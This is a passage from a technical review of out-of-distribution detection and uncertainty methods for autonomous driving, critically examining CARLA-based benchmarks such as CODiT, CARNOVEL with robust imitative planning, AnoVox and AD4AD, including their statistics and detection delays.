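Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a guarantee that doesn't need exchangeability. Their monitor predicts a range for a car's future safety margin and adjusts its error level δₜ after every step:

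δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the error level, which widens later ranges. The average miss rate approaches δ for any sequence of inputs, but slowly. If δ is 0.05, γ is 0.01 and the error level starts at its target, the bound still allows the average miss rate to differ from δ by 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The bound therefore guarantees little about a single braking manoeuvre of a few seconds.

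### Results of the braking test

The table shows some of the settings that Cai and Koutsoukos tried. N is the number of reconstructions per frame for the VAE and the number of frames in the window for SVDD.

| Detector | N | Ordinary episodes with a false alarm | OOD episodes missed | Average delay, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.9 |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 |
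| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 |
| SVDD, lower threshold | 20 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 12.0 |
| SVDD, higher threshold | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 |

Both detectors caught every OOD episode, on average in less than a second. Part of the delay occurs because the rain increases gradually, by only 2 to 10 levels in 20 frames. SVDD takes about 2 milliseconds per frame. The VAE takes 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions. With twenty, it takes 75 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

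These results are less conclusive than they look because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay under 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes. Knowing the shift in advance can shorten the delay. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the delay of a cumulative-sum detector rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when it no longer had a description of the shift.

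The test also contains little ordinary driving. One typical episode lasted seven seconds, so the 108 ordinary episodes amount to about 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour. The false alarm counts also cover only those 108 episodes, so they leave out any alarms raised in the other 92 before the rain passed 20.

The single false alarm in the fourth row suggests that correlation between frames affected the result. The threshold there was 16, apparently on the natural logarithm of the martingale. If the p-values were independent and uniform, fewer than one window in eight million would exceed it, and the ordinary episodes contain only about 15,000. The p-value formula may also have contributed, since it can return exactly zero, which would make the martingale infinite.

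In a second CARLA test, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on the road to mislead a driving network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, and the car crashed in 69 of them. All the alarms are correct under shift labels, but 36 would be false under failure labels. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each braking episode at the first alarm, so the braking test doesn't show whether the alarm came early enough to prevent a collision.

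### CODiT: scoring windows instead of frames

If a camera freezes, every image still shows an ordinary street, and only the sequence is wrong. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) therefore score windows of 16 consecutive frames. They trained a network to recognise whether they had left a window unchanged, doubled its speed by skipping frames, shuffled it, reversed it, or reversed only its second half. The anomaly score is the network's error on this task, which should be larger for unfamiliar sequences because the network has learned how ordinary driving unfolds.

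For the CARLA tests, CODiT repeats the task 20 times with randomly chosen changes, which gives 20 p-values per window. It combines them by Fisher's method. If n p-values have the product t, the combined value is

t × Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

For example, five p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.00001 and a combined value of 0.011. CODiT raises an alarm when the combined value is below the chosen false alarm rate.

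Kaur and colleagues draw only one window from each of 13 calibration drives to keep the windows independent, so no single p-value can be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07. They prove that the probability of a false alarm on one in-distribution window doesn't exceed the chosen rate, but the proof assumes that the p-values are independent, even though they are all computed from the same window. If an unusual in-distribution window has a p-value of 0.1 under each of the five changes, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.011, when the correct value may be closer to 0.1.

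The proof also doesn't cover a whole drive, because that would require a fresh calibration set for every window. Kaur and colleagues consider this too slow, so they reuse the same set. In a separate CARLA experiment, CODiT's false alarm rate stayed close to its target on average, while the VAE detector's was far below its target. This is useful evidence, but the experiment's calibration windows, about 2,800 in total, overlapped and so lacked the independence the proof requires.

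The main CARLA test starts from 27 drives recorded on a clear day. Kaur and colleagues used image-editing software, rather than CARLA's own weather, to add rain, fog, snow or darkness that gradually became stronger. The altered images didn't affect the driving. The table shows two results from *CODiT*, the AUROC and then the average delay, in windows, at a threshold that lets 95% of ordinary windows pass. The β-VAE detector scores how far a frame's compressed code departs from a normal distribution, and the optical flow detector tracks movement between frames.

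| Added condition | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.536; no detection | 0.921; 0.15 | 0.842; 5.3 | 0.997; 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.520; 33.1 | 0.410; 19.7 | 0.861; 5.4 | 0.997; 0 |
| Snow | 0.532; no detection | 0.975; 0.33 | 0.959; 0 | 0.967; 0 |
| Night | 0.509; 72.8 | 0.956; 4.1 | 0.751; 85.4 | 0.989; 1.4 |

CODiT has the highest AUROC in every condition except snow. In snow, the β-VAE flagged 99.7% of the altered windows and CODiT flagged 86.5%, a much larger difference than the one between their AUROCs. The β-VAE's delay in fog is about what random alarms on 5% of windows would produce.

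The VAE column shows Cai and Koutsoukos's method, which missed none of their 92 rainy episodes but is close to guessing here. Their tuned thresholds can't explain the difference, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The scenery may be one reason, since every braking episode showed much the same approach to a stopped car and rain was one of the few things that varied, while longer drives pass many different scenes that are hard to reconstruct. The added rain may also look different from CARLA's.

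Kaur and colleagues simulated a frozen camera by repeating one image from a random point in each drive. The VAE and β-VAE detectors, which process frames separately, did poorly, and CODiT outperformed the optical flow detector. CODiT has an advantage because shuffling or reversing identical frames changes nothing, so its network can identify the transformation only by chance. But a car waiting at a red light would produce nearly the same input, so CODiT could raise false alarms there unless the calibration drives include enough stops.

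A journal version, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), extends the guarantee to drives of any length by merging the values of all their windows. One merging rule, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smallest value by the number of windows. It remains valid when windows are correlated, but it is strict. In a drive of 100 windows, an alarm at the 5% level requires a value below 0.0005.

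### A car that accelerates too hard

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) tests a CARLA agent that also approaches an obstacle, deciding every tenth of a second whether to brake or accelerate. One experiment increased the car's acceleration by 10%. The other replaced clear midday weather with hard rain at sunset, which made the agent's vision network overestimate distances. After either change, the agent sometimes hit the obstacle.

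Their detector uses prediction error, as detectors built on world models do, but keeps its sign. If M is the learned transition function, the error at each step is

Dₜ = M(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) − Sₜ.

In the training environment, these errors should scatter around zero. If the car accelerates harder than the model expects, they lean to one side, and a t-test checks whether their average over T steps is too far from zero to be noise:

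τ = D̄ / (σ̂/√T).

Here D̄ is the average error and σ̂ is the usual spread of the errors. The test can detect a bias too small to see in any one step. A bias of 0.28 standard deviations gives a τ of about 0.28 after one step but 1.98 after 50, which is just significant at the 5% level. A second network predicts the normal spread in each state, so the test allows for situations that are always hard to predict. Probabilistic ensembles of dynamics models can also predict this spread.

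The AUROC was 0.82 for the stronger acceleration and 0.93 for the rain. But Gardille and Ahmad consider the test significant only after more than 50 steps, or five seconds, which is most of the seven seconds that Cai and Koutsoukos's car took to come to a complete stop. A fault in the acceleration also has no observable effect while the car is braking. Mittag and colleagues' benchmark includes this kind of fault through an option that alters the dynamics only when the agent takes one particular action.

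The detector caught the rain indirectly, through its effect on the distance estimates. If the vision network overestimates every distance by 20%, a car that gets 2 metres closer appears to get 2.4 metres closer, which is inconsistent with its speed. A constant error of 5 metres would leave the apparent movement unchanged, so the detector could miss it, even though the error is large enough to cause a crash.

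Gardille and Ahmad describe their evaluation as preliminary. Their two-page student abstract covers one scenario with two changes and includes no comparison with another detector. They say the method keeps false positives low but don't report the false-positive rate. The t-test also assumes independent errors, but prediction errors in driving often persist from one step to the next, so 50 steps may provide much less evidence than 50 independent errors would.

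### Work from 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies of similar shifts do not measure detection delay. *VehDyn* (2026) adds the physical effect missing from CARLA's rain by connecting CARLA to CarSim, a vehicle mechanics simulator, and varying the friction between tyres and road. Lower friction lengthened the braking distance, especially at high speed. The car's turning and rolling motions did not vary as simply with friction, so a detector that used only those motions might miss a slippery road. The benchmark tests whether world models predict these motions correctly, but its clips could also test a detector like Gardille and Ahmad's.

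Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, changed a car's mass and maximum steering angle to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values in another simulator, MetaDrive. They aimed to adapt the policy to these changes rather than detect them. Their world model predicts the car's own motion separately from its surroundings, so errors in its motion predictions might reveal a mechanical fault without also increasing in unfamiliar scenery, although the paper doesn't use them that way.

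Any new detector of altered dynamics should also have to beat a simple one. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard reinforcement learning tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and used about 600 times less computation.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, applied the surprise signal from the Atari tests to CARLA. They corrupted up to five of the car's sensors with faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images, and found that surprise rose with the strength of the noise. As it drives, their agent uses only the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise in its world model. It kept more of its reward than the alternatives as sensors failed, although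 at least one sensor always worked. The study evaluated the agent by its reward, so it has no false positive rate or detection delay to compare with the earlier results. Minimising surprise also risks favouring an input with no information, because such an input can't contradict the model's prediction.

*SRP* (2026) uses failure labels instead of shift labels. It compares monitors for predicting the failures of three driving systems on 220 CARLA routes in several towns and kinds of weather. Unfamiliar images can be a poor guide to such failures. In a study of recorded driving, Advani scored how unusual a planner's camera features were, and the scores predicted the planner's errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.500).

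Tests that change only one setting at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In a CARLA scene from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a parked ambulance partly hid a stop sign during heavy rain. Together, the rain and the obstruction delayed recognition of the sign until the situation was unsafe.

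## CARLA: unfamiliar road layouts

CARNOVEL, an early CARLA benchmark, changes the shape of the road. Heavier rain changes only the camera image, and stronger acceleration changes only the car's response. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL to test whether a driving agent can recognise an unfamiliar scene and still drive through it safely. At the time, the main CARLA competition let agents train on the same scenarios it used to test them.

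### One training town and 27 test scenes

All the models learned by imitating CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town01, one of the simulator's maps. They then drove in four groups of new scenes:

- *Abnormal turns*: seven scenes with turns that aren't right angles.
- *Busy town*: eleven scenes.
- *Hills*: four scenes.
- *Roundabouts*: five scenes.

For each scene, Filos and colleagues fixed a start and a destination and ran ten trials from random initial simulator states. A trial succeeds if the car reaches the destination without an infraction, such as a collision or a traffic violation.

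### Robust imitative planning

The method under test, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses several networks that rate driving plans. A plan y is a short sequence of future positions. Given the current observation x, network k gives the plan a log-likelihood, log qₖ(y|x), which is high if the autopilot would probably have driven that way. The networks learn from different random samples of the same recordings, so they should agree on roads like those in Town01 and may diverge elsewhere. The anomaly score is the variance of their ratings:

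u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y|x)].

The Udacity ensembles disagreed about a steering angle, while these networks disagree about a whole plan.

In a post with the same title as the paper, OATML (2020), the Oxford research group behind the method, separates uncertainty that more training data would reduce from uncertainty due to missing information. An example of the second kind is a junction where turning left and turning right can both be valid until the driver has a goal. RIP's variance, measured across its networks' ratings of a plan, is meant to capture only the first kind. A single network's likelihood mixes the two. The network has to divide its probability between the turns, so it rates each plan lower even if the junction is familiar. If all the networks divide it the same way, the variance is still low. The variance can also fail, because it is zero when every network rates a plan equally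 badly.

To choose a plan, RIP finds the one whose lowest rating is highest:

y\* = arg max over y of { minₖ log qₖ(y|x) + log p(G|y) }.

The second term rewards plans that end near the goal G. The planner starts from a random plan and adjusts its positions step by step to raise the total. A milder version of RIP replaces the minimum with the average. An optimistic version, included for comparison, uses the maximum.

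Suppose a car reaches a roundabout and considers two plans that end equally close to the goal:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the central island | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

The worst-case planner goes around the island, because −6 is higher than −9. The averaging and optimistic planners drive across it, as would a planner that used only network 1 or network 2.

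The sample code in OATML's post contains a mistake that matters to anyone reusing the method. For the worst-case planner, it takes the minimum of the negated ratings and then minimises the result, which gives the optimistic planner instead. The code is only a sketch, so the published experiments don't necessarily contain the same mistake.

### Scores for detection, recovery and adaptation

Filos and colleagues define three scores in addition to success and infractions:

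- The *detection score* is the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over windows of four seconds.
- The *recovery score* is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail.
- The *adaptation score* is the gain in success rate as the agent receives more expert demonstrations.

The paper gives no numbers for the detection and recovery scores. To test detection, the researchers collected 50 scenes in which each method crashed and examined its uncertainty four seconds before the crash. From a graph of accuracy at different thresholds, they conclude that RIP's variance is a useful warning, while the negative log-likelihood of a single network is not. They describe only scenes that led to a crash, so the experiment doesn't establish how often the variance would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive through Town01.

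They infer from the success rates that RIP has a higher recovery score than its competitors. The success rates also put rough limits on that score. On roundabouts, RIP's worst-case planner succeeded in 21 of 50 trials and a single network succeeded in 10. If the trials could be matched one to one, RIP would have succeeded in 11 to 21 of the 40 trials that the single network failed, which gives a recovery score of 28% to 53%.

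### Results on the 27 scenes

The table gives the success rate, followed by infractions per kilometre. Conditional imitation learning follows commands such as "turn left". Learning by cheating trains a camera-based network to copy a teacher that has access to the simulator's true state. The deep imitative model (DIM) plans with a single network of the kind RIP uses.

| Method | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
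|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation | 66%; 7.0 | 5%; 11.5 | 60%; 4.7 | 20%; 3.6 or 4.6 |
| Learning by cheating | 0%; 5.8 | 20%; 4.0 | 50%; 1.6 | 8%; 3.7 |
| Its teacher | 3%; 3.7 | 65%; 2.6 | 5%; 3.4 | 0%; 6.5 |
| DIM | 74%; 5.6 | 47%; 8.5 | 70%; 6.9 | 20%; 6.2 |
| RIP, optimistic | 69%; 7.9 | 51%; 3.7 | 75%; 5.5 | 6%; 6.8 |
| RIP, average | 84%; 7.9 | 65%; 5.9 | 98%; 0.3 | 38%; 5.5 |
| RIP, worst case | 87%; 4.9 | 63%; 3.2 | 88%; 1.8 | 42%; 4.3 |

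The paper gives two infraction rates for conditional imitation on roundabouts. Its column headings multiply the infraction figures by a thousandth, which would mean the averaging planner had about 0.002 infractions across all 40 hill trials. The text gives the same result as 0.26 infractions per kilometre, which is far more plausible.

The most informative comparison is with the optimistic planner, which also uses an ensemble but did worse than the single network on abnormal turns and roundabouts. An ensemble alone is therefore not enough. The gain comes from giving weight to the networks that score a plan poorly. Averaging does this too, because an average of logarithms falls sharply when one network assigns a plan a very low likelihood.

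RIP's lead is less consistent for infractions. On abnormal turns, RIP's averaging planner succeeded more often than DIM but had more infractions per kilometre. On roundabouts, Learning by cheating had fewer infractions per kilometre than either version of RIP, although it completed only 8% of the trials. A car can have a low rate if it drives a long way without reaching its destination.

Filos and colleagues describe the margins beside their success rates as standard errors, but several of them match standard deviations across ten runs. For example, the worst-case planner's roundabout result is 42% with a margin of 6.32 points, which is exactly what results if nine runs passed two of the five roundabouts and one run passed three. The standard error would then be only 2 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the planner's lead over DIM's 20%. But such regular results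 suggest that the planner kept passing the same two roundabouts, in which case the 50 trials provide little more evidence about new roundabouts than five would.

### Asking an expert

RIP uses the disagreement between its networks to change the plan directly, without raising an alarm. In the adaptive version, AdaRIP, an expert supplies a demonstration when the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold. The car follows the demonstration, and the networks update on it.

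The expert in Filos and colleagues' tests was CARLA's autopilot, although they write of a human driver. They tried AdaRIP on one difficult scene from each of the four groups, with up to three demonstrations. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, although they show this only in graphs. They didn't compare AdaRIP with an agent that asks at random moments, so the gain may come from the demonstrations themselves rather than from using the variance to decide when to ask. They also acknowledge that the networks can lose earlier skills when they are updated.

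Computing time is another obstacle, because the planner has to query every network repeatedly while the car is moving. Choosing among 64 fixed plans taken from the training recordings was 20 times faster and worked well on familiar roads, but it wasn't useful in new scenes.

### Can recovery measure detection?

CARNOVEL has the agent act on its uncertainty, so it tests whether the uncertainty signal leads to better driving. The Udacity studies left this open, because a detector can predict crashes well without preventing any. However, the benchmark can't separate the quality of the detector from the quality of the planner.

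RIP's anomaly score is the variance of the plan it has chosen, so it depends on the planner. In the roundabout example, the averaging planner chooses to cross the island, which gives a score of 14.2, while the worst-case planner goes around it and gets 0.7. With a threshold of 5, the same networks in the same scene would raise an alarm only under the averaging planner. If the car gets round safely, whether the lack of an alarm is correct depends on the labels, as it did in SelfOracle's light rain.

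A related problem with the crash test is that RIP and DIM crashed in different sets of 50 scenes, so their warnings were not judged on the same accidents. It would be cleaner to run all the detectors on the same recordings, and then respond to every alarm in the same way in live driving.

Good driving that has nothing to do with uncertainty also raises the recovery score. Filos and colleagues expect the score to be zero for a method oblivious to novelty. The method in *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reached 80% on the roundabouts without using an ensemble's disagreement. Its recovery score would be at least 75% by the calculation used for RIP. It reached 100% on hills and 76% in the busy town, but its 83% on abnormal turns was slightly below RIP's 87%.

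The system divides driving into modules for recognising obstacles, predicting a goal and planning a route to it. It measures positions by their distance along the path set by the navigation waypoints and their distance sideways from it. In these coordinates a roundabout resembles a straight road, so the new layout differed from the training roads much less in the planner's input than in the camera images. This may explain much of the improvement.

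### Held-out towns in 2026

CARNOVEL is now mainly of historical interest. Recent studies often hold out whole CARLA towns, and their results vary enormously:

| Study | Training towns | Success in unseen towns |
|---|---|---|
| *DriveVLM-RL* | Town02 | 5.8% to 14.3%, averages of three methods |
| Khanzada and Kwon | Town05 and Town06 | 36.6% in Town03, 85.6% in Town04 |
| *CORAL* | Town05 | 68% or more in seven towns |

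*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three reinforcement learning agents in four unseen towns. Its own method had the lowest success rate, but its collisions were slower, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the others. *CORAL* (2026) trained a policy that uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and had a success rate of at least 93% in Town03. The routes and sensors differ between the studies, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It shows that the label "unseen town" is a poor guide to how difficult the shift is, since one agent may nearly always fail in a town that another handles easily.

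Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, isolated the effect of road layout by keeping the weather clear and removing all traffic. They trained each agent five times from different random seeds and counted each trained agent, rather than each drive, as one data point. However, the agents are not given directions for turns, which may explain some of the failures.

Their training method also discourages part of the world model from encoding which of the two training towns the car is in. The combined method drove better than the comparison agents in both held-out towns. But features that leave out the town's identity could also make it harder to detect that a town is new. Müller and colleagues described this tension between generalisation and detection. The study includes no detector, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

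*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied the same approach outside CARLA. It used 50 road layouts from the city of Parma and reserved ten of them, including motorway sections, for OOD tests.

### Pairing each new scene with a familiar one

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) consists of 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA's Town13. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road shape and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other adds a single targeted change, drawn from 17 new types, whereas moving to a new town changes many things at once. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be driven.

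The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. One model, SimLingo, fell from 79% to 55%. The largest losses came in scenes that required unusual behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. In one such scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. These cases would also be hard for RIP, which can choose well only if its networks rate some safe plan reasonably highly. If the recordings contain few examples of stopping in the road, every network may give stopping a low rating.

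*Fail2Drive* does not include a detector, but its paired routes would be suitable for testing one. Any consistent difference in anomaly score between the two routes in a pair would have to come from the change, not the location. The benchmark also includes harmless changes, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane, where the right response is to drive on. Whether an alarm there is correct would again depend on the labels. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that use language, already uses the benchmark.

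### Uncertainty and fallback plans since 2025

Recent work suggests that uncertainty predicts failure, but only loosely. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used dropout to measure uncertainty in 113,000 drives on 10,000 held-out maps. The failure rate was 1% in the least uncertain tenth of drives and 15% in the most uncertain tenth. If an alarm flagged every drive in the most uncertain tenth, 85% of those alarms would be false, counting an alarm as correct only when the drive failed.

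Uncertainty can also be high on familiar roads. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 highest uncertainty peaks in a CARLA run on a benchmark used for training. Of these, 83 occurred during interactions with other road users, and only seven involved collisions.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses AdaRIP's idea of asking for help. Disagreement within an ensemble determines when its learning agent requests advice.

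A more accurate warning can make the driving worse. On a different driving benchmark, *Centaur* (2025) found that switching to a cautious fallback plan lowered the driving score whichever uncertainty measure triggered it. The measure that identified failures best triggered the fallback most often and led to a lower driving score than a less accurate measure. When the system instead updated its network at test time, the most accurate measure gave the best driving score. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) studied the response separately by comparing fallback methods in CARLA that all used the same path planner and steering controller.

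An agent's ranking can also depend on the metric. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) measured how often CARLA agents correctly decided whether to stop or continue. The agent BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving agent, at 0.26. CARLA can also produce different outcomes from the same traffic seed, so an unchanged agent that fails a scene once and passes it the next time may appear to have recovered.

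## CARLA and MetaDrive: strange objects and abnormal driving

*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) keeps the roads, weather and traffic as they were in training and adds one anomaly, such as a cow in the lane or a car ahead that brakes abnormally hard, whereas CARNOVEL and its successors change the road itself. It contains 245,600 frames of such driving, recorded in CARLA. Detectors have to mark where the anomaly is in these recordings. They don't have to predict a crash, and their output doesn't affect how the car drives.

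### What counts as normal

Earlier camera benchmarks often treated the object classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street scenes, as normal and everything else as anomalous. A dog then counts as an anomaly even if unlabelled dogs appear throughout the training images, and a detector that has learned to treat dogs as normal is penalised. In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues argued that real driving data collected at scale will always contain unlabelled anomalies. They concluded that defining normality precisely requires full control over both the training and test data, which in practice means using a simulator.

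AnoVox therefore defines normality by the contents of its training recordings:

- *The car*: one model of car, its sensors and their positions, and the rule-based agent that drives it.
- *The surroundings*: eight CARLA towns and 13 combinations of weather and light.
- *Other road users*: vehicles and pedestrians from CARLA's standard library, moving under its standard controls.

The definition includes the driving agent because the car's own actions affect what its sensors record. Strange objects cause traffic jams, so the simulator reroutes other cars around them using a driving program that never appears in training. To keep the test data consistent with the definition, AnoVox gives those cars a separate label so that researchers can leave them out of the scoring. It also excludes training scenarios in which other vehicles brake sharply, because sharp braking is one of the anomalies.

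### 178 objects and one manoeuvre

The content anomalies are 178 objects that are visible in a single frame: 33 animals, 53 household items, 67 "special" objects such as statues and Pokémon, 12 natural objects such as rocks, nine large objects that fall over, and four aircraft. The scenario generator places animals, household items and special objects near the centre of a lane on the car's route. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds at ten frames a second, and the traffic lights along the route stay green so that the car reaches the anomaly in time.

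In every temporal anomaly, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, and a detector needs several frames to recognise this. Bogdoll and colleagues included only this type because each type would take a lot of engineering, and they ran no detectors on it. In a separate paper, *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) adapted a surveillance video detector to this kind of problem by training it on normal driving seen from the car.

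Most scenarios use one forward camera and one lidar on the roof, while others add more cameras and lidars. In the content scenarios, the anomaly is visible in 14.8% of camera frames but 74.8% of lidar scans, probably because the lidar scans in every direction. The same moment can therefore be anomalous for one sensor and normal for the other.

### Comparing a camera with a lidar

A camera detector scores pixels and a lidar detector scores points in space, so their results aren't directly comparable. AnoVox converts both to voxels, small cubes of space. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres, is 64 metres high, and contains 5.12 million voxels, each half a metre wide. A voxel counts as anomalous if the sensor point nearest its centre belongs to an anomaly.

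The conversion favours cameras in one respect, because it places each pixel in space using the simulator's true depth. Estimating depth from the images didn't work well enough. The conversion also makes anomalies rarer. A cow measuring 2 × 1 × 1.5 metres fills about 24 voxels, and a very small object can disappear if another object determines its voxel's label.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained two existing detectors on 2,975 normal frames. The camera detector, Rejected by All (RbA), flags regions that don't match any known object class, and reached an AUROC of 0.573. The lidar detector, REAL, reached 0.433, worse than guessing. Both had to flag essentially all the normal voxels to find 95% of the anomalous ones. RbA had reached the same detection rate on earlier benchmarks of real photographs with a false positive rate below 12%.

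Part of the drop comes from the voxels, since both detectors scored higher on the original sensor data. REAL also missed an important part of its usual training, which uses artificial unknown objects. The developers offer another explanation, which is that detectors on many image benchmarks can react to differences in lighting or sharpness between a pasted object and the photograph around it. AnoVox doesn't have this mismatch because the same engine renders the cow and the road.

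*UMAD* (2024) suits AnoVox's definition of normality better because it needs no object classes. Its world model learns only from normal recordings and reconstructs both the camera image and the lidar scan. The detector finds areas that the model reconstructs badly and turns them into object outlines with an unsupervised segmentation network.

### Eight visual detectors on 1,850 frames

*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a small part of AnoVox, using methods developed mainly for factory inspection. The study used 1,850 camera frames from ten scenes, included only content anomalies, and trained every detector on normal frames.

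All eight detectors start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large image collection, which turns each patch of the frame into a list of features. They differ in how they judge those features:

- *Stored features*: PatchCore keeps a set of representative normal patches and measures the distance from a new patch to the nearest one. PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution at each position in the image and uses the Mahalanobis distance, as MDX does on Atari. CFA also stores normal features, but first adapts them so that normal patches cluster more tightly.
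- *Teacher and student*: STFPM trains a student network to copy the backbone's features on normal frames, and flags places where the copy is poor. RD4AD and Dinomaly train a decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features, and Dinomaly uses transformers for both parts.
- *Probability*: FastFlow learns a reversible transformation that gives normal features a simple distribution, then flags features with low probability.
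- *Artificial anomalies*: SuperSimpleNet adds disturbances to normal features and learns to recognise them.

Image-level metrics measure how well a detector identifies frames that contain an anomaly, while pixel-level metrics measure how well it marks the anomalous pixels. At the pixel level, AUPRC is more informative than AUROC because anomalous pixels are so rare. Another metric, per-region overlap, gives each object equal weight regardless of its size.

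The table lists selected combinations of detector and backbone. Genilotti and colleagues measured time per image on an Intel i5 computer as a stand-in for a car's hardware.

| Detector, backbone | Image AUROC | Image F1 | Pixel AUROC | Pixel AUPRC | Memory, MB | Time, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 148 | 195 |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 149 | 45 |
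| Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 38 | 19 |
| CFA, MobileNet | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 7 | 18 |
| PaDiM, DeiT-Small | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 205 | 1,200 |
| STFPM, DeiT-Small | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 177 | 35 |
| FastFlow, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 117 | 28 |
| RD4AD, DeiT-Small | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 156 | 103 |
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 184 | 333 |
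| SuperSimpleNet, DeiT-Small | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 97 | 32 |

Dinomaly with the small DeiT-Tiny backbone offers the best compromise. It marks anomalies as well as the larger version does, uses a quarter of the memory, and could process about 50 frames a second. At the other extreme, PaDiM with the WideResNet backbone needs 3.9 gigabytes and 24 seconds per image. A light backbone doesn't guarantee speed, since PaDiM takes 150 milliseconds even with DeiT-Tiny.

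PatchCore almost always identifies the frames that contain a strange object but marks the wrong pixels. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this error to its stored patches, which contain no information about position. PatchCore may also be identifying the frames partly by something other than the object. Removing the object from each frame and scoring the frame again would test this.

The near-perfect image scores come from a test set with little variety. Its 1,850 frames come from ten scenes, an average of 185 frames per scene. That is about the length of one AnoVox scenario, which contains a single anomaly. If each scene is one scenario, the test set contains at most about ten different anomalies, filmed repeatedly from slightly different distances. The F1 scores are also optimistic because they use whichever threshold worked best on the test set.

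Genilotti and colleagues report that about 14.8% of frames contain anomalies, but that is also the figure for all of AnoVox, so the share in this subset may differ. No more than about 20% of the test frames can be anomalous, because SuperSimpleNet's lowest image F1 was 0.33. A detector that flags every frame has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of anomalous frames, and the F1 at the best threshold can't be lower than that.

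Dinomaly repeatedly failed on distant or tiny objects and on scenes with curves in the road. Missing distant objects is a serious weakness in a warning system because the car has less time to react once an object is close.

Detectors may also perform differently on real sensor data. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriveOSS* that CARLA benchmarks such as AnoVox differ too much from real sensor measurements. They recorded 12,661 frames from a real car in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions, with obstacles such as ladders, shopping carts and office chairs on or beside the road. The training and test routes don't overlap, so a detector can't benefit from having seen the background during training.

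### Familiar objects in misleading places

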